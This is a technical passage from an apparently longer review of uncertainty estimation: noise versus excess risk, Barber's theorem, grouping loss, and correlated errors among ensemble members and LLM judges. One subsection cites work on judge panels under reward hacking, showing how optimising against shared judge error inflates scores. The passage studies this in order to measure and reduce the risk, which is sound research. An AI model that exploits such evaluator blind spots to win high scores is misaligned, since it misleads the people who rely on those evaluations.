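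Sanderink's strongest evidence that u(x) works is that losses rise steadily with it. The middle two columns below show average losses for shares sorted into fifths by u(x). The last column shows the losses expected if returns were unpredictable, with shares sorted by d, their ranked distance from the middle of the list, instead of u(x). In that case, a share's expected loss is ¼ + d².

| Fifth of shares | 2016–2023 | From 2024 | Unpredictable returns |
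|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.265 | 0.253 | 0.253 |
| Second | 0.267 | 0.275 | 0.273 |
| Third | 0.297 | 0.308 | 0.313 |
| Fourth | 0.354 | 0.366 | 0.373 |
| Highest | 0.400 | 0.427 | 0.453 |

The pattern from 2024 on is close to what chance alone would produce. Sanderink recognises part of the problem, which is that a share at the top of the list can fall further than one in the middle. This is why u(x) had a median correlation of 0.616 with the strength of the model's signal. Reducing investment in proportion to u(x) would therefore cut the positions with the strongest signals, so Sanderink trims only the most uncertain 15 per cent. But because shares at the top have further to fall, we cannot conclude from the rising losses that u(x) measures avoidable error.

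### An error predictor cannot see a change that leaves the inputs alone

The ranking model largely stopped working from 2024, when the average correlation between its ranking and actual returns fell from 0.072 to 0.010. The error predictor did not signal the failure. The average of u(x) was slightly lower during the 2024 episode than at other times. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) explains why the error predictor could not have signaled it.

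An error predictor trained across several market regimes learns the average risk at x over those regimes, weighted by how likely each one is given x. Suppose the noise is always 4, and the main predictor is exactly right in one regime and off by 3 in another. The risk is 4 in the first regime and 13 in the second. If both are equally common and their inputs look the same, the error predictor learns 8.5. Subtracting the noise of 4 gives an estimated excess of 4.5 in both regimes, although the true excess is 0 in the first and 9 in the second.

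Averaging the error predictor's output over many shares doesn't help. If the inputs have the same joint distribution in both regimes, so does anything computed from them, and using it to guess the regime is no more accurate than flipping a coin. More generally, when both regimes are equally likely, the guess is correct with probability at most ½(1 + δ), where δ is the total variation distance (from 0 to 1) between the two input distributions. Sanderink notes that research on changing data streams had already established the basic limit.

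In an image experiment, averaging predicted errors over 10,000 images detected corruption of the images with an AUROC of 0.955, but when only the labels changed, the AUROC was exactly 0.500. On the share data, averages of the error predictor's output identified the ranking model's bad days with an AUROC of about 0.55. A monitor based mainly on how well the model's recent rankings had turned out reached 0.721 over the whole period and 0.750 from 2024.

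These figures come from historical simulations by a single author on one group of shares, and the final period lasted only 14 months. The ranking model also missed its preset target in that period. The mathematical limit does not depend on these simulations. A monitor that uses outcomes can overcome the limit, but only after a delay, because the outcome of a 20-day forecast isn't known for 20 trading days.

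## Why one label per input cannot separate noise from ignorance

Without further assumptions, ordinary labelled examples cannot supply the noise estimate that DEUP subtracts, so repeated measurements are needed. The simplest argument for this concerns the information available to one particular model. A stronger theorem covers every method, including those with full access to the inputs.

### Two worlds with the same labels

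Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, give the example of a model that looks at an X-ray scan and predicts whether the bone will need a cast. For a large group of scans, it predicts 0.5. In world A, every scan in the group is ambiguous and has a true probability of 0.5. In world B, half of the scans clearly call for a cast and the other half clearly do not, but the model cannot tell them apart. Under log loss, in nats:

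| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of a cast | 0.5 for every scan | 1 for half, 0 for half |
| Share of scans labelled "cast" | half | half |
| Loss of a 0.5 forecast | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Noise | 0.693 | 0 |
| Excess risk | 0 | 0.693 |

The argument that the model's data cannot distinguish these worlds has three premises:

- No scan appears more than once.
- Each scan has one label.
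- The model treats all the scans in the group alike.

Because of the third premise, the model can use only a list of labels. In world A, each label is a fair coin flip. In world B, the scan determines the label, but each scan is drawn at random and is equally likely to come from either half. Since every label belongs to a new scan, the list is a series of independent fair coin flips in both worlds. Anything computed from it, such as an average loss or a calibration test, therefore has the same distribution in both, however many scans are added. A second independent label for each scan would distinguish the worlds, because the two labels would always agree in world B but only half the time in world A.

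This conclusion applies to what one model extracts from the scans. In world B the images do contain the answer, and a better model might find it.

### Barber's theorem

If the full scans are available, excess risk is identifiable in the strict sense, because the joint distribution of scans and labels determines the true probability for almost every scan. But a researcher has only a finite sample from that distribution. Barber asked what such a sample can guarantee in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020).

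Let π(x) be the true probability that the label is 1 at input x. A method sees n independent labelled examples and returns an interval C(x) for π(x) at a new input. It is distribution-free at level 1 − α if

P( π(X) ∈ C(X) ) ≥ 1 − α for every distribution of inputs and labels

The probability here covers both the training examples and the new input, so the interval may be wrong at some inputs if it is right often enough on average. Barber's first theorem states that any such method must also satisfy

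P( Y ∈ C(X) ) ≥ 1 − α for every distribution in which no single input has positive probability

An interval that reliably contains the probability must contain the label just as reliably, and the label is always 0 or 1. If every label is a fair coin flip, a 90 per cent interval must include both 0 and 1 at least 80 per cent of the time.

A second theorem gives a lower limit, independent of n, on the interval's average length. For 90 per cent intervals, the limit is 0.9 if the true probability is 0.5 everywhere, 0.5 if the true probability is 0.9 everywhere, and zero if the inputs determine every label.

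A short construction explains the first theorem. We can draw a billion scans with their labels from the original distribution, list them, and define a second distribution that picks scans at random from the list. Each listed scan has one fixed label, so there is no noise, and the true probability is 0 or 1 and equals the label. The method's guarantee also covers this second distribution, so its interval must contain the label of a new scan at the guaranteed rate. The probability that 1,000 training scans and one new scan from the list include a repeat is at most 0.0005. Without a repeat, they look exactly like a sample from the original distribution, so the interval must contain the label almost as often under the original distribution. A longer list makes the difference arbitrarily small.

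The same construction limits what anyone can prove about noise. Suppose a method gives a lower limit on the average noise that is correct at least 95 per cent of the time for every distribution. The list world has no noise, so the limit there must be zero at least 95 per cent of the time. It must then be zero about as often when the labels are coin flips. Without assumptions about the distribution, no sample can show that any part of a predictor's loss is noise, or that its excess risk is below its total loss.

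In world B, someone may find a model that predicts the labels well, which would prove that the original model had a large excess risk, but in world A nobody can prove that no such model exists.

### Assumptions that restore identification

Statisticians routinely estimate probabilities from single labels by making assumptions about the world. A common one is smoothness, which means that similar inputs have similar probabilities. Neighbouring scans then act as approximate repeats. If half of the scans in a large neighbourhood need casts, and every scan's true probability is within 0.1 of that average, then the noise is at least 0.673 nats at every scan, and a forecast of 0.5 has an excess of at most 0.020. World B violates the assumption if clear positives and clear negatives lie close together under the method's measure of similarity.

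Smoothness also helps less as the number of input variables grows. If π(x) cannot change faster than some fixed rate and x has d variables, the error of a good nearest-neighbour estimate shrinks roughly as n^(−1/(2+d)). Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.1 takes 1,000 examples with one variable and a trillion with ten. The degree of smoothness is also usually unknown. Barber cites earlier work showing that an interval at a given point cannot both stay valid for rough functions and become as short as a smoother function would allow.

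Another option is to assume that the model class contains the true probabilities. A learner who assumes that all scans in the group have the same probability would conclude from the labels that this probability is 0.5 and all the loss is noise, while one who assumes that each scan determines its label would conclude that all the loss is excess. The labels available to the X-ray model fit both assumptions. Bayesian methods need the model class to contain the true probabilities for their posterior to settle on them, but Ahdritz and colleagues note that this assumption is often very difficult or impossible to test.

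Noise can also be separated from ignorance if it is known in advance, as with the measuring instrument in the previous section, provided the instrument's stated error is right. A yes-or-no label has no separate variance, because its noise depends on the unknown probability. One could instead assume that each scan has a correct label and that doctors record the wrong one 10 per cent of the time. The noise would then be 0.325 nats, and the excess risk of a 0.5 forecast would be 0.368 nats. The assumption of a single error rate fails if some scans are harder to label than others.

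Barber's theorem does not apply if inputs recur. A hospital might record only a patient's age group and which bone is injured. Each combination would occur many times, and the fraction of those patients who got a cast would estimate the true probability of a cast for that combination. But this measures the noise for a predictor that sees only those two facts, not for one that sees the scan.

*SphUnc* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an identifiability claim can depend on its assumptions. Its system predicts outcomes for groups of interacting people and represents each person's state as a direction in space. It takes the epistemic term from the spread of possible directions and the noise variance from a separate output. It then combines the two into a total using a learned function that never decreases when either term rises.

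Their proposition is that the observed variance of the outcome identifies both terms, up to a rescaling. It assumes that the epistemic signal has a known relationship to the spread of directions, and that the noise is unrelated to that spread. The proof also requires that no two pairs of values produce the same total. This is a very strong condition, because any continuous function that rises with both terms violates it. If the total were a simple sum, for example, 13 could be 4 + 9 or 10 + 3. The condition therefore assumes most of what the proposition is supposed to establish. The proposition also uses the variance of the outcome given the input, which is all noise under the definitions in the first section.

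Fu and colleagues report that, on a dataset of peer networks, removing the identifiability constraints lowered their model's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, from 78.5 to 74.0 and raised its calibration error from 0.022 to 0.042. This is evidence that the constraints improve prediction, but the true noise level was not known, so the experiment could not show whether the model separated noise from ignorance correctly.

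### Networks that predict a distribution over probabilities

Some networks are designed to learn epistemic uncertainty directly. Instead of one probability θ, they output a distribution Q over possible values of θ. A narrow Q is supposed to mean that the network has little epistemic uncertainty about θ, and a wide Q that it has a lot. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) examined whether training on labels gives any incentive to make the width of Q reflect the network's epistemic uncertainty.

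One training loss averages the ordinary loss over Q. Suppose Q puts half its weight on 0.9 and half on 0.1. The average log loss is then ½(−ln 0.9 − ln 0.1), or 1.204 nats, for either label. A Q with all its weight on 0.5 has a loss of 0.693 nats. Log loss and the Brier score are convex, so by Jensen's inequality the loss at the mean of Q is never greater than the average loss over Q. Training therefore favours a Q with all its weight on one point. If a coin is tossed once and lands heads, the best Q under this loss puts all its weight on θ = 1, as if the learner were certain that the coin always lands heads.

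Applying the loss to the mean of Q avoids this collapse, but the loss then doesn't depend on Q's spread. If Q puts all its weight on θ = 0.5, it has the same mean as if it splits its weight evenly between 0 and 1, so both versions get a loss of 0.693 on every label. These two beliefs describe worlds A and B, and a single label per scan gives no evidence for one over the other.

A third type of loss averages over Q and adds a penalty, λ times the KL divergence from Q to a uniform distribution. This stops Q from collapsing, but λ then determines its width. For log loss and a coin with a share h of heads, the best Q is proportional to

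θ^(h/λ) (1 − θ)^((1−h)/λ)

The Bayesian posterior after N tosses, starting from a uniform prior, has the same form with N in place of 1/λ. Setting λ to 0.01 therefore makes the network output the uncertainty appropriate to 100 tosses, however many it was trained on. With equal numbers of heads and tails, the standard deviation of Q is 0.049 after either ten tosses or a million, when it should be 0.139 after ten and 0.0005 after a million. Shrinking λ as the data grow would fix this for a coin, but Bengs and colleagues object that the uncertainty would still be set from outside. For a network with varied inputs, choosing λ would also require knowing how many examples are relevant to each input.

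As data accumulate, a learner's uncertainty should shrink and its Q should converge on the truth. Bengs and colleagues prove, for a general class of losses, that the averaged loss fails this standard and that the penalised loss fails it if λ is too large or too small.

In the paper's simulation, uncertainty decreases with sample size, although the paper concludes that it does not. The simulation measures uncertainty as the entropy of the best Q, which is 0 bits when Q is a single point and 9.967 bits when Q is uniform. For a fair coin with λ = 10, the entropy fell from 9.958 bits after 10 tosses to 8.190 after 1,000 and 4.870 after 100,000. It should have stayed about the same with a penalty on every toss, as in the paper's formula. The later values fall by 1.66 bits for each tenfold increase in data, which is what a single penalty on the whole dataset would produce. The simulation does support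 the narrower conclusion that the scale is arbitrary, since with λ = 0.1 the entropy after 100,000 tosses was 1.575 bits instead of 4.870.

The coin has repeated labels, so these examples contain enough data to estimate θ. The problem is using losses that score Q against one label at a time. Bengs and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only the losses proposed so far and don't rule out a better one. In a one-dimensional test in *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024), a network of this type gave high uncertainty estimates in a region where its predictions closely matched the truth.

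The criticism has less force against DEUP. Bengs and colleagues say that a suitable loss should account for what the learner has already learned. Lahlou and colleagues answer that DEUP uses the training data through its density and variance features. DEUP also has a well-defined target, the average of observed losses, and doesn't train a distribution over probabilities. That answers the objection about training but not the two-worlds argument, because in the X-ray example the correct predicted loss is 0.693 nats in both worlds, whatever the noise.

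### Bounds from single labels

Even with one label per input, a better predictor gives a lower limit on the excess risk and the total loss gives an upper limit, as in the first section. Suppose a second model finds a feature that divides the X-ray scans into two equal groups, and on new scans 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other need casts. Predicting 0.8 and 0.2 gives a loss of 0.500 nats, compared with 0.693 for the original forecast of 0.5, so the original forecast has an excess between 0.193 and 0.693 nats. An even better model would raise the lower limit, but by Barber's construction only an assumption about the world can reduce the upper one.

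The comparison needs labels that were not used to choose the model. If someone tries many models and keeps the one that does best on the held-out set, part of its apparent advantage will be luck.

This lower limit is closely related to grouping loss, the part of the excess that remains after calibration. Let c(x) be the average true probability among all inputs that receive the same forecast as x. Under squared error on a yes-or-no label, the average excess of a predictor f is

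E[(f − π)²] = E[(f − c)²] + E[(c − π)²]

The first term on the right is the calibration loss, which comes from forecasts that are wrong on average. The second is the grouping loss, which comes from giving the same forecast to inputs with different probabilities. The X-ray model is calibrated in both worlds, so its calibration loss is zero. Its grouping loss is zero in world A and 0.25 in world B.

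Calibration loss can be estimated from one label per input because it depends only on the average label at each forecast. For grouping loss, *Uncertainty in the LLM era* (Varoquaux, 2025) describes an approach that divides the inputs into regions. A decision tree learns the regions from one set of labels, and a separate set supplies the average label in each. By the law of total variance, the grouping loss is the variance between regions plus the variance that remains within them. The variance within regions cannot be negative, so the variance between them, which is measurable, is a lower bound on the grouping loss. In the example, the two groups with rates of 0.8 and 0.2 have a variance of 0.09 between them, so the grouping loss is at least 0.09. Replacing the forecast of 0.5 with the group averages would reduce the squared error by the same amount.

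Small regions create a false signal of grouping loss. In world A, the share of casts in regions of 20 scans would vary by chance with a variance of 0.0125, and an estimator that did not subtract this variance would report grouping loss where there is none. Large regions can hide real differences. In world B, a tree that cannot separate the two kinds of scan would find no grouping loss. Johnson and colleagues note that grouping loss has accessible lower bounds but is difficult to bound from above.

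### Estimating the cost of suboptimal decisions

*Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models* (Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan, 2026) developed this approach into estimators of grouping loss and of excess decision risk, the extra loss from acting on an imperfect forecast. The method fits the tree to the errors of the calibrated forecast, Y − c(x), to find regions where the forecast is consistently too high or too low. It requires labels and a forecast for each input, but no access to the model's training.

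Melo and colleagues describe the estimators as asymptotically consistent, meaning that they approach the right value as data accumulate. For an estimate based on regions to do this, the true error must eventually vary little within each region, while each region still receives enough labels for a reliable average. This is compatible with Barber's result because a consistent estimator converges for each fixed distribution, but no single sample size is large enough for all of them. With 1,000 labels, the estimator could not distinguish labels set by coin flips from the list of a billion scans with fixed labels, although the grouping loss of a 0.5 forecast is zero for the coin flips and 0.25 for the scans.

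Excess decision risk depends on what someone does with the forecast. Suppose an unnecessary cast costs 1 and a missed one costs 4. A cast is then worthwhile if its probability is at least 0.2. If the model and the Bayes predictor would lead to the same decision, the excess cost is zero. If they lead to different decisions, it is

5 × |π(x) − 0.2|

where 5 is the sum of the two costs. A forecast of 0.5 leads to a cast for everyone. In world A that is the best decision, so there is no excess cost. In world B half of the patients receive an unnecessary cast, so the average excess cost is 0.5.

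*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025), an earlier paper from the same line of research, splits this cost into a part caused by miscalibration and a part caused by grouping loss. It gives an exact formula for the miscalibration part and upper and lower bounds for the grouping-loss part. The split helps users decide whether recalibration is enough or the model needs further training. Varoquaux explains that the bounds use the spread of true probabilities, which has to be estimated from regions. If the regions miss some of that spread, the upper bound can be too low.

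The method of Melo and colleagues also estimates the excess cost for individual inputs, but each estimate is still an average over a region, because the method corrects the forecast using the region's average error. If only 10 per cent of the scans in a region need casts, the corrected probability is 0.1 and the estimated excess cost of giving a cast is 0.5. If 30 per cent need them, the corrected probability is above the threshold and the estimated excess cost is zero. But in world B, the other 70 per cent would still get unnecessary casts, at an average excess cost of 0.7 per scan in the region.

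Melo and colleagues applied the estimators to language models answering questions whose outcomes contained real noise. They found substantial grouping loss, though it was lower in larger models and in models with instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions). The instruction-tuning result deserves some caution because an earlier abstract of the paper, *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models*, reported that such tuning increased the grouping loss. The estimators also identified subgroups of questions on which a model was consistently overconfident or underconfident.

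A cascade of models can use the same estimates to decide when to call a larger, more expensive model. A small model answers first, and the cascade passes the question on only if a better answer seems likely. Varoquaux contrasts two questions on which a language model might be uncertain: which shirt he is wearing today and when Einstein was born. A larger model would have no more information about the shirt, but it may well give the right date of birth. Total uncertainty could be high for both questions, but only the second is worth passing on.

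Varoquaux shows such a cascade running through Llama models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Melo and colleagues report that passing questions with high excess decision risk to a stronger model gave higher accuracy at lower cost than competing methods. This is good evidence that the estimates help rank questions by how much a stronger model would improve the answer. A cascade can benefit from a correct ranking even if the estimates are too low, so its success is weaker evidence that their sizes are right.

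## When every ensemble member makes the same mistake

Suppose all five members of an ensemble forecast a 0.9 chance of rain when the true chance is 0.1. Their disagreement and mutual information are zero because both measures only compare the members with each other. But the excess risk is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.1), or 1.76 nats. Based on the forecast, we would expect a loss of 0.325 nats and attribute all of it to noise, but the real expected loss is 2.08 nats.

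Ensemble members usually share only part of their error. The more strongly their errors are correlated, the less of the total error shows up as disagreement.

### Correlation between the members' errors

Take M members under squared loss. Over some group of inputs, let each member's error, fₘ − μ, have mean zero and variance s, and let any two members' errors have correlation r. Each member's average excess risk is then s. The error of the mean prediction is the average of the M errors, so its variance combines M variances and M(M − 1) covariances:

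excess of the mean = (1/M²) [M s + M(M − 1) r s] = s (r + (1 − r)/M)

The members' average excess equals the excess of their mean plus the disagreement, as an earlier section showed. The expected disagreement is therefore what remains of s:

disagreement = s (1 − r)(1 − 1/M)

With s = 1, r = 0.8 and M = 5, the mean prediction has an excess risk of 0.84 and the disagreement is 0.16. (Dividing by M − 1 instead of M gives a disagreement of s(1 − r), or 0.2.) Raising M to 50 lowers the excess risk only to 0.804, and no number of members can bring it below rs, which is 0.8.

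The table gives the values for five members with s = 1. The last column is M/(1 + (M − 1)r), the number of independent members whose average would have the same excess.

| Correlation r | Disagreement | Excess of the mean | Effective number of members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Here, disagreement falls as excess risk rises because the two add up to s, which is fixed at 1. If s varies between inputs but r does not, disagreement still ranks the inputs correctly on average. The ranking fails if r varies too, for instance if members err in different ways on familiar inputs but all give the same default answer on unfamiliar ones.

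### Predictions alone cannot reveal the shared part

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no statistic computed from the members' predictions can recover their shared error. They study panels of judges, which are models that score the quality of other models' responses. Judge j gives a response of true quality q the score q + eⱼ, where eⱼ is the judge's error. For any function h of the response that averages zero, the scores and the disagreement between judges would be the same if the true quality were q + h and each judge's error were eⱼ − h, but the shared error would differ by h. Telling the two cases apart requires an outside measure of quality, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor, or an assumption about the structure of the errors.

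An anchor also has errors. If these are independent of the judges' errors and have variance τ², they add τ² to the apparent variance of the shared error and leave the judges' disagreement unchanged. A held-out label is an anchor whose τ² is the aleatoric noise, so with a single anchor we still have to separate noise from excess risk.

Two anchors with independent errors solve this problem, and paired labels (two outcomes drawn independently for the same input) can serve as those anchors. In the earlier example, with a prediction of 13, a true mean of 10 and a noise variance of 4, the product of the gaps between the prediction and two independent outcomes averages 9, which is the true excess risk. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations, estimates from such products stayed within 0.002 of the correct value at every noise level.

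Suitable anchors were harder to find for real tasks. The scores of two held-out models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one model's scores must have been a poor measure of quality on those prompts. If the anchors share an error with the judges, the product misses it.

Shared error does more damage when a system searches for high scores. Suppose it generates K responses and keeps the one with the highest average score. Afrin and Shihab show that the panel then overstates the chosen response's quality by an average of at most √(2v ln K), where v is the variance of the panel's mean error. This holds if the tails of the errors are no heavier than a Gaussian's and the panel has no constant bias. For five judges with s = 1 and 32 responses, the limit is 1.18 if the judges' errors are independent and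 2.41 if their correlation is 0.8.

### Where shared error comes from

Members can share an error for several reasons:

- The training data may lack examples from some region, or chance may have skewed the sample that every member learns from.
- The architecture may rule out the right answer, as with the straight lines fitted to a curve in the first section.
- The objective may have the wrong optimum. Networks that minimise absolute error learn the median, so for exponentially distributed waiting times with a mean of 10 minutes they would all predict 6.9.
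- Pretraining may discard information. Networks built on one frozen image encoder cannot distinguish two images to which the encoder gives the same features.
- The labels may be wrong in a systematic way.

Label errors are the hardest to notice, because they usually affect the held-out data as well. Suppose a faulty gauge records rain on 90 per cent of mornings when the true figure is 10 per cent. Every member that fits these records forecasts 0.9. On held-out records from the same gauge, the average loss is 0.325 nats, which is the loss expected if 0.9 were the true probability. Nothing in the data reveals that the forecasts have an excess risk of 1.76 nats on the actual weather.

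Afrin and Shihab cite some experimental evidence about pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues studied ensembles of reward models, which score responses during the training of language models. The ensembles helped more when their members already differed before fine-tuning than when they differed only during it, but all members still shared some failures.

### Better training can remove the disagreement

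One might expect shared error to shrink as training improves. Young proves that for one kind of model, better training removes the disagreement and leaves the epistemic uncertainty in place. The model takes a whole dataset and a query as its input, and trains on many problems drawn from a prior. The theorem has three conditions:

- The networks can represent the best forecast given the dataset, and this forecast is the only optimum of the training loss.
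- With enough training, every member approaches that forecast, whatever its random seed.
- The measure of disagreement is bounded, changes continuously with the forecasts and is zero when they are identical.

Since all members approach the same forecast, any such measure of their disagreement approaches zero, however many members there are. The mutual information between the unknown and the outcome is a property of the problem, so training cannot change it.

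Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on the noisy version of the two-region example, where the chance of a 1 in the unsampled region is either 0.1 or 0.9, and repeated the experiment ten times. Early in training, the ensembles' mutual information averaged 0.231 nats. After 3,000 times as much training, it had fallen to 0.00035 nats. The correct value was 0.368 nats throughout.

The early estimate was closer only by accident, because it came from the random starting weights. If the ensemble members were samples from the posterior, half would predict values near 0.1 and half near 0.9, and the mutual information would be about 0.368. Training with log loss instead moves each member toward 0.5, which has the lowest expected loss.

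The theorem does not directly cover an ordinary deep ensemble trained once on one dataset. Young considers such an ensemble closer to the opposite case from an earlier section, in which the scale of the starting weights determines how much the members disagree.

### Shared errors among language models

Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two large sets of multiple-choice results. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

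| Source of results | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

On the HuggingFace data, a shared developer raised the agreement by about 7 percentage points and a shared base architecture by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for developer and architecture.

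Some wrong options are more plausible than others, which raises agreement above the random rate. This is still shared error, because models that all choose the same wrong option show no disagreement. If the answer key is wrong, however, two models that both answer correctly are counted as sharing an error, and this happens most often with accurate models. Mistakes in the keys would therefore make the figures somewhat overstate the problem.

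Kim and colleagues also graded models against the answers of one model, the judge, instead of the answer key. Mistakes that a model shared with the judge counted as correct, which overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge. Labels from a similar model are therefore a poor check on shared error.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated the effective number of members for nine language models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. 100 people had labeled each of the 1,000 items, and a model's answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority label. The errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the effective number above about 2.6.

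All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1 per cent of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02 per cent. The effective number of independent models was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, so ambiguous items do not explain the result.

Human panels scored between 4.0 and 5.8 across three datasets, about twice as high as the models. This comparison favours people because Kohli simulated each panel by drawing ten labels independently from the pooled answers, which removes any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes.

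The average correlation between models' errors also does not determine how often all the models fail at once. Suppose A and B are each wrong half the time, independently, and C is wrong whenever A and B are both right or both wrong. No pair is correlated, yet all three fail together a quarter of the time, compared with an eighth if they were fully independent. If C is instead wrong only when exactly one of the others is, the three never fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared estimates based on pairwise correlation with actual failures across 67 models. On open-ended mathematics, coding and science questions, the estimates underestimated the rate at which all models failed by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. On multiple-choice versions of the same science questions, all models failed together at a rate close to zero, perhaps because lucky guesses are more common.

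### When disagreement still ranks errors

Disagreement can remain useful if the quantity of interest cancels much of the shared error. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six language models answer 60 survey questions as if they were random people from one of 12 countries. Real surveys supplied the correct share of people choosing each answer. All six models shared 58 per cent of the error variance, and 65 per cent of that shared part was the same in every country.

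An error that is the same in every country cancels out when you subtract one country's share from another's. If the models overstate support for a policy by 15 points in both France and Japan, the difference between the two is still right. Disagreement should therefore predict errors in differences better than errors in single shares, and it did. Zerhoudi counted an estimate as invalid if it was clearly off by more than 10 percentage points. Disagreement was higher for an invalid difference than for a valid one 87 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for single shares.

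These figures are partly due to the test itself, because random variation in the models' answers both raises disagreement and affects which estimates count as clearly right or wrong. Leaving that variation out of the test lowers the figures to 78 and 63 per cent, though the gap remains. Many errors also remained despite the good ranking. When Zerhoudi set aside the fifth of differences with the most disagreement, the invalid share of those the test could settle fell from 63.7 to 54.8 per cent.

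Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, found a similar pattern in a learned simulator for a four-legged robot. The simulator has five predictors and penalises actions on which they disagree. Over forecasts up to 100 steps ahead, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the actual error, and it ranked errors better than the number of steps did. But a band of one standard deviation, which should contain 68 per cent of errors, contained 16 per cent at one step and 4.6 per cent at 100.

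Two design choices caused the predictors to make similar errors. The five predictors share a recurrent core, so 89 per cent of each one's parameters are identical to the others'. The software also feeds their average prediction back to all five at every step, which keeps their forecasts from drifting apart. Letting each predictor continue from its own output instead raised the 100-step figure from 4.6 to 33 per cent.

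Singh then trained complete networks independently. This improved the ratio of error to disagreement by a factor of 1.8 to 2.0, but the intervals remained too narrow. At one step, the squared error was still 2.6 times what the disagreement implied. At 100 steps, with each network following its own predictions, the intervals contained 48 per cent of errors for three networks tested on all ten recorded episodes, and 60 per cent for five networks tested on two episodes.

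Some of the improvement may come from size rather than independence, because the separate networks had 3.5 times as many parameters in total. Shared error may also explain only part of the shortfall, because error was measured against the recorded state and so includes any noise in the recordings, which disagreement is not supposed to capture.

Away from the training data, ensemble disagreement can fail even to rank predictions by their error. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested five predictors of how a simulated running robot responds to actions, all built on the same frozen image encoder. When the actions came from a trained policy, close to the training data, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with the error. With random actions, the correlation was 0.027, indistinguishable from zero. The correlation weakened as either the starting situation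 or the actions moved further from the training data.

The formula predicts this if r changes on unfamiliar inputs, but Vakalis did not measure r. The failure was also not universal. In two other families of models, the rank correlations were 0.776 and 0.417 over a range of starting situations and actions.

### Whether an error predictor escapes

An error predictor learns from held-out losses, which include the error that all ensemble members share. In the opening example, the average loss on real outcomes is 2.08 nats, and subtracting 0.325 nats of noise gives the correct excess of 1.76. This works if the held-out data has correct labels and includes examples from the region in question.

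With records from the faulty gauge, the error predictor would learn to predict a loss of 0.325, and the estimated excess would be zero. In Young's two-region example, the error predictor could only extrapolate to the unsampled region. The share-ranking model from an earlier section failed in a third way, because the market changed while the inputs looked the same.

The same can happen without any change over time if the error predictor uses the same features as the ensemble. Where those features do not distinguish good forecasts from bad ones, the error predictor gives both the same estimate, which is their average loss.

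Lahlou and colleagues gave their error predictor a measure of how densely the training data cover each input, which should help where data are sparse. Vakalis tested a simpler version, a score that gives equal weight to disagreement and distance from the training data. The score raised the rank correlation by 0.024 in the family where Vakalis developed it, but lowered it by 0.020 and 0.028 in the other two. These results are for fixed weights on one task, and refitting the weights for each model might prevent the declines.

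### Outside labels and varied members

The most direct remedy is to get labels from a source that does not share the fault. Unpaired labels are enough to detect an average error, because the noise averages out. In the example with a mean prediction of 13, the outcomes are 3 lower on average, and 100 labels measure this gap with a standard error of 0.2. But if the prediction is 3 too high in half of the region and 3 too low in the other half, the average error is zero, and detecting the errors requires smaller regions or paired labels.

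Zerhoudi tested how well outside labels carry over from some countries to others. For each survey question, Zerhoudi estimated the models' shared error from human answers in seven countries, then subtracted it from the models' predictions for five other countries. The average error fell from 0.194 to 0.129. Subtracting corrections estimated for other questions raised it to 0.246, so the improvement came from information about each question. The correction moved every member's prediction by the same amount, so disagreement between members did not change.

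The correction helped most on questions where the error was similar across the seven countries. The average error fell by 0.123 in the third of questions with the most consistent errors, and by 0.019 in the third with the least consistent. The method also requires human answers to the same question, so it cannot correct errors on a new question.

Varied data sources can turn shared error into disagreement. If half of the ensemble learns from the faulty gauge and half from a sound one, the members forecast 0.9 and 0.1. The mutual information rises from zero to 0.368 nats, and the excess risk of the averaged forecast falls from 1.76 to 0.368 nats. The disagreement shows where to check, though not which gauge is faulty. However, each member may have less data to learn from, which increases its error.

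The evidence for mixing model families is weaker. Kohli found that errors had an average correlation of about 0.44 between models from the same family, only slightly above the 0.39 between models from different families, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. Keeping only the best model from each of the seven families lowered the effective number of independent models from 2.18 to 1.93. Part of this drop came from having fewer models, since seven models at the original correlation would be equivalent to 2.09 independent ones. The rest arose because the best models tended to fail on the same items, which matches what Kim and colleagues found for accurate models. If diversity could halve the average correlation to 0.20, nine models would be equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

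Weighting the members differently helps little. The reliable weighting methods that Kohli tried closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent models would achieve. Afrin and Shihab compared a plain average of five judges with five other rules for choosing among 32 answers to mathematics problems, and none of the five rules chose clearly better answers than the average. If every member makes the same error, any weights that sum to one leave it unchanged.

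## How the estimates perform when the true noise is known

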